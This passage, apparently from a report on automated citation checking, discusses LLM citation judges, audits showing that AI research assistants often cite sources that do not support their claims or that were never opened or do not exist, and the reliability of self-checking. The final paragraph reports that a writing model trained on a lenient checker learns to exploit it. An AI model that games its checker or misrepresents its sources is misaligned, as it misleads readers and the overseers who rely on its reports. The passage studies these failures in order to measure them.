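The instructions for step 4 matter a lot. The judging model in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, may use only the quoted passage as evidence, and when it cannot decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one that gives the claim less credit. The model also distinguishes claims that overstate the source from claims that add something the source does not mention. For example, the labour ministry overstated its source if it turned "expect to try" into "use", and added a point if it wrote that the managers were satisfied with the tools.

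*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, distinguishes badly sourced claims from false ones. It requires one verdict on whether the cited source supports the claim and another on whether all the available evidence does. Finding a good source later does not change the first verdict. If the software could not obtain the cited source, the verdict is insufficient material rather than contradiction.

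Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as citation judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, all from one long report covering 25 subjects. They had altered about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a date or reversing a cause and its effect. Six models proposed verdicts for the answer key, and a person reviewed all of them and settled the disagreements.

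The judges rejected 86% to nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the kind of alteration. But they also rejected many sound citations, from 18% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for GPT-OSS-120B. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences between models were not statistically significant. Price did not predict accuracy, even though the most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

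The base-rate problem applies here too. In the medical studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled, 16.9% of quotations were wrong. At that rate, a judge that catches 90% of errors would correctly flag about 152 of every 1,000 citations. If it also rejected 18% of the 831 sound ones, it would flag another 150, so about half its flags would be right. If it rejected 47% of them, it would flag 391 sound citations, and only 28% of its flags would be right.

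### Do research assistants' citations support their statements?

Researchers have used judges like these to audit AI systems that answer questions with citations. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used a system called SourceCheckup to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Doctors who independently assessed the results reached similar conclusions. Unsupported statements seem to cluster in particular answers, because more than half of GPT-4o's answers had none, whereas if they were spread at random, only about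 a third of three-statement answers would have none (0.7³ = 0.34).

Later audits cover deep research agents, which search the web many times and then write a report. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 12.5% of statements from GPT-5's research mode were unsupported, and that only 40.3% of citations from Gemini's research mode were accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions, using software to check whether each link worked, whether the page covered the claim's subject, and whether it supported the claim.

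| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who clicks on a link and sees a page about the right subject has learned little about whether the citation is sound. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average drop is 42 percentage points, or 53% of the starting values, but they report it as "approximately 42%". Leung and colleagues, who work in the same group at the accounting firm PwC, repeat the 42% figure uncorrected.

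The scores in the table are probably too low. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, whether or not the writer meant that. It also scored uncertain cases as failures. If the judge rejects sound citations as often as the judges that Leung and colleagues tested, it lowers the scores considerably. For example, a judge that rejects 30% of sound citations and accepts 5% of bad ones would give a model with 80% sound citations a score of 57%. These problems are less likely to explain the ranking of models or the drop in scores with more searching, although a judge may be stricter with some writing styles than others.

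Other benchmarks give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It warns that such scores rest on the assumption that the cited pages exist, and reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses in its own tests were fabricated. If a tenth of the links are fabricated and a benchmark finds that 80% of the rest support the claims they are cited for, only 72% of all the links do.

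Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, found no confirmed invented references among 4,979 citations from a clinical tool that retrieves papers before it answers. They note that they checked whether the cited papers exist, not whether those papers support the tool's claims. Reporting the result as "OpenEvidence's citations are accurate" would therefore overstate it, which is a common mistake. Developers have since replaced the models tested in all these audits, so the rates are weak evidence about today's assistants.

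### Sources that software cannot check

A paywall stops the support check at the second step. Samsonau expects his tool to be able to download the full text of about 30 references in a typical paper with 50. The tool checks only that the other 20 exist, unless the paper's author supplies the files. The missing sources are not a random sample, because only some journals charge for access.

Reports without an identifier are a bigger problem in AI governance than in medicine. Crossref and similar databases mainly list academic work, while 54% of the citations that Tran and colleagues collected were to websites. A tool that searched only scholarly databases would probably have flagged all 28 submissions in South Africa's reference list, along with many real reports by governments and think tanks. Samsonau's tool also lowers a source's reliability score if it is a news article or a guide. That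 may suit a physics paper, but a news report is often the best source a policy document can cite for an event.

When a page moves, a link check can fail a real source or pass a missing one. Onweller and colleagues give a page that returns an error the same score as one that never existed. The link test that Leung and colleagues use passes any address that returns a normal response, including an old report's address that now redirects to the website's home page. Only the later steps could reveal that the report had gone.

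The hardest case is a source that repeats the claim without evidence. Leung and colleagues tell their judges to check whether the facts and numbers in the claim are "present in the URL content". The blog post that gives the 40% figure without a link would pass, and so would a newspaper article that quotes Europol's 90%, because each contains the number.

A primary source can be wrong even when it is cited accurately. Samsonau also offers an experimental score for a paper's contribution, calculated from its text. With reference checking switched off, the 2010 paper on public debt and growth ranked second among 20 well-known papers, ahead of the one that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The debt paper had calculation errors that could not have been found by reading its prose.

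### From one link to a whole chain

Checking every link separately is not enough either, because a judge may accept each small change of wording while the total change is large. The last document also needs to be compared with the primary source. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which studies claims passed between AI agents, makes this comparison with software that estimates whether one sentence implies another. If the original claim and a later version imply each other, they are equivalent. If only the later version implies the original, the claim has expanded, and if only the original implies the later version, it has contracted. If neither implies the other and they do not conflict, the claim has drifted or been lost.

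The scheme would classify the ministry's "40% of managers use AI" as "drifted" when compared with the survey's "48 of 120 managers at software firms expect to try it." But it would classify a version that had lost only the sample size as "contracted," which sounds harmless, although readers need that number to judge the evidence. A version that keeps its source label can also pass every check and still repeat a false claim.

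AI systems also create citation chains. In a small pilot, *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) found citations to works that the system had never opened, for claims it had taken from an intermediate document. A reviewer could compare 28 citations with excerpts from the credited works. The excerpts fully supported eight, partly supported eight and did not support twelve. Work summarised in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) suggests a mechanism, since one model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage had supplied the statement.

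Several systems attempt part of the backward trace. *SurveyGen-I* (2025), which writes literature surveys, follows a promising citation to the paper that introduced an idea, but reads only the abstract. Samsonau's tool downloads the cited papers and checks whether the works in their bibliographies exist, but does not download those works. It could therefore find that a cited paper relies on an invented reference, but not that the paper misreports a real one. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) goes furthest, extracting chains of several citations from a network of papers and using a language model to reason through them step by step. This requires a network with the text already attached, which exists for academic papers but not for the blogs, press releases and consultancy reports through which claims about AI usually pass.

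Obtaining the documents and deciding which citation a claim depends on when a sentence has three are bigger obstacles than computing power. Samsonau's tool takes up to 30 minutes to check a paper with 50 references on a single consumer graphics card. Running the same check on each of the 30 papers it can download would take about 15 hours, and tracing one claim would take far less because the software could ignore everything else. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) listed tracing evidence to its original source as a direction for research, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) still describes robust tracing of claims through AI systems as an open problem.

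### When the same model writes and checks

An official might ask an assistant to draft a report and then ask it to verify the citations. This catches some mistakes, because checking one claim against its source is easier than combining fifty claims in a draft. But a model that misread a passage while drafting may misread it in the same way while checking. Samsonau cites research in which models that tried to correct themselves without outside information usually made their answers worse.

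Suppose a draft has 20 unsupported claims. A checker that catches 90% of them, and whose errors are unrelated to the writer's, leaves 2 in the text. If half of the 20 come from misreadings that the checker shares, it misses all 10 of those and still catches 90% of the other 10, so 11 remain. In both cases, the report's author would be told that the citations had been checked.

Using models from different companies to check citations should help, but their errors may not be independent. Leung and colleagues tested eight models as judges, and pairs of them agreed on 77% to 94% of decisions. The highest agreement was between models from different companies, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of this agreement was on correct answers. But on the support questions on which the six labelling models had disagreed, each of those six matched the human verdict only 43% to 67% of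 the time. Two of the eight judges had also helped produce the labels used to score them, which may have inflated their scores.

A model that saw a familiar claim such as the bottle-of-water figure hundreds of times in training may also accept it without finding it in the source. Samsonau suggests that smaller models may make better checkers because they have weaker expectations. This is a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the finding that price did not predict accuracy. A simpler precaution is to give the checker the claim and the full source, without the draft's summary or reasoning, and to require the exact sentence that supports the claim. Text-matching software can then confirm that the sentence appears in the source, and a person can read it in a few seconds.

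Developers face a related problem when they train a writing model on a checker's verdicts. Leung and colleagues warn that a lenient checker rewards bad citations, so the model learns to exploit it, while a strict one may teach the model to hedge or cite less. The checker's approval then becomes weaker evidence of quality, because training has selected for whatever the checker approves.
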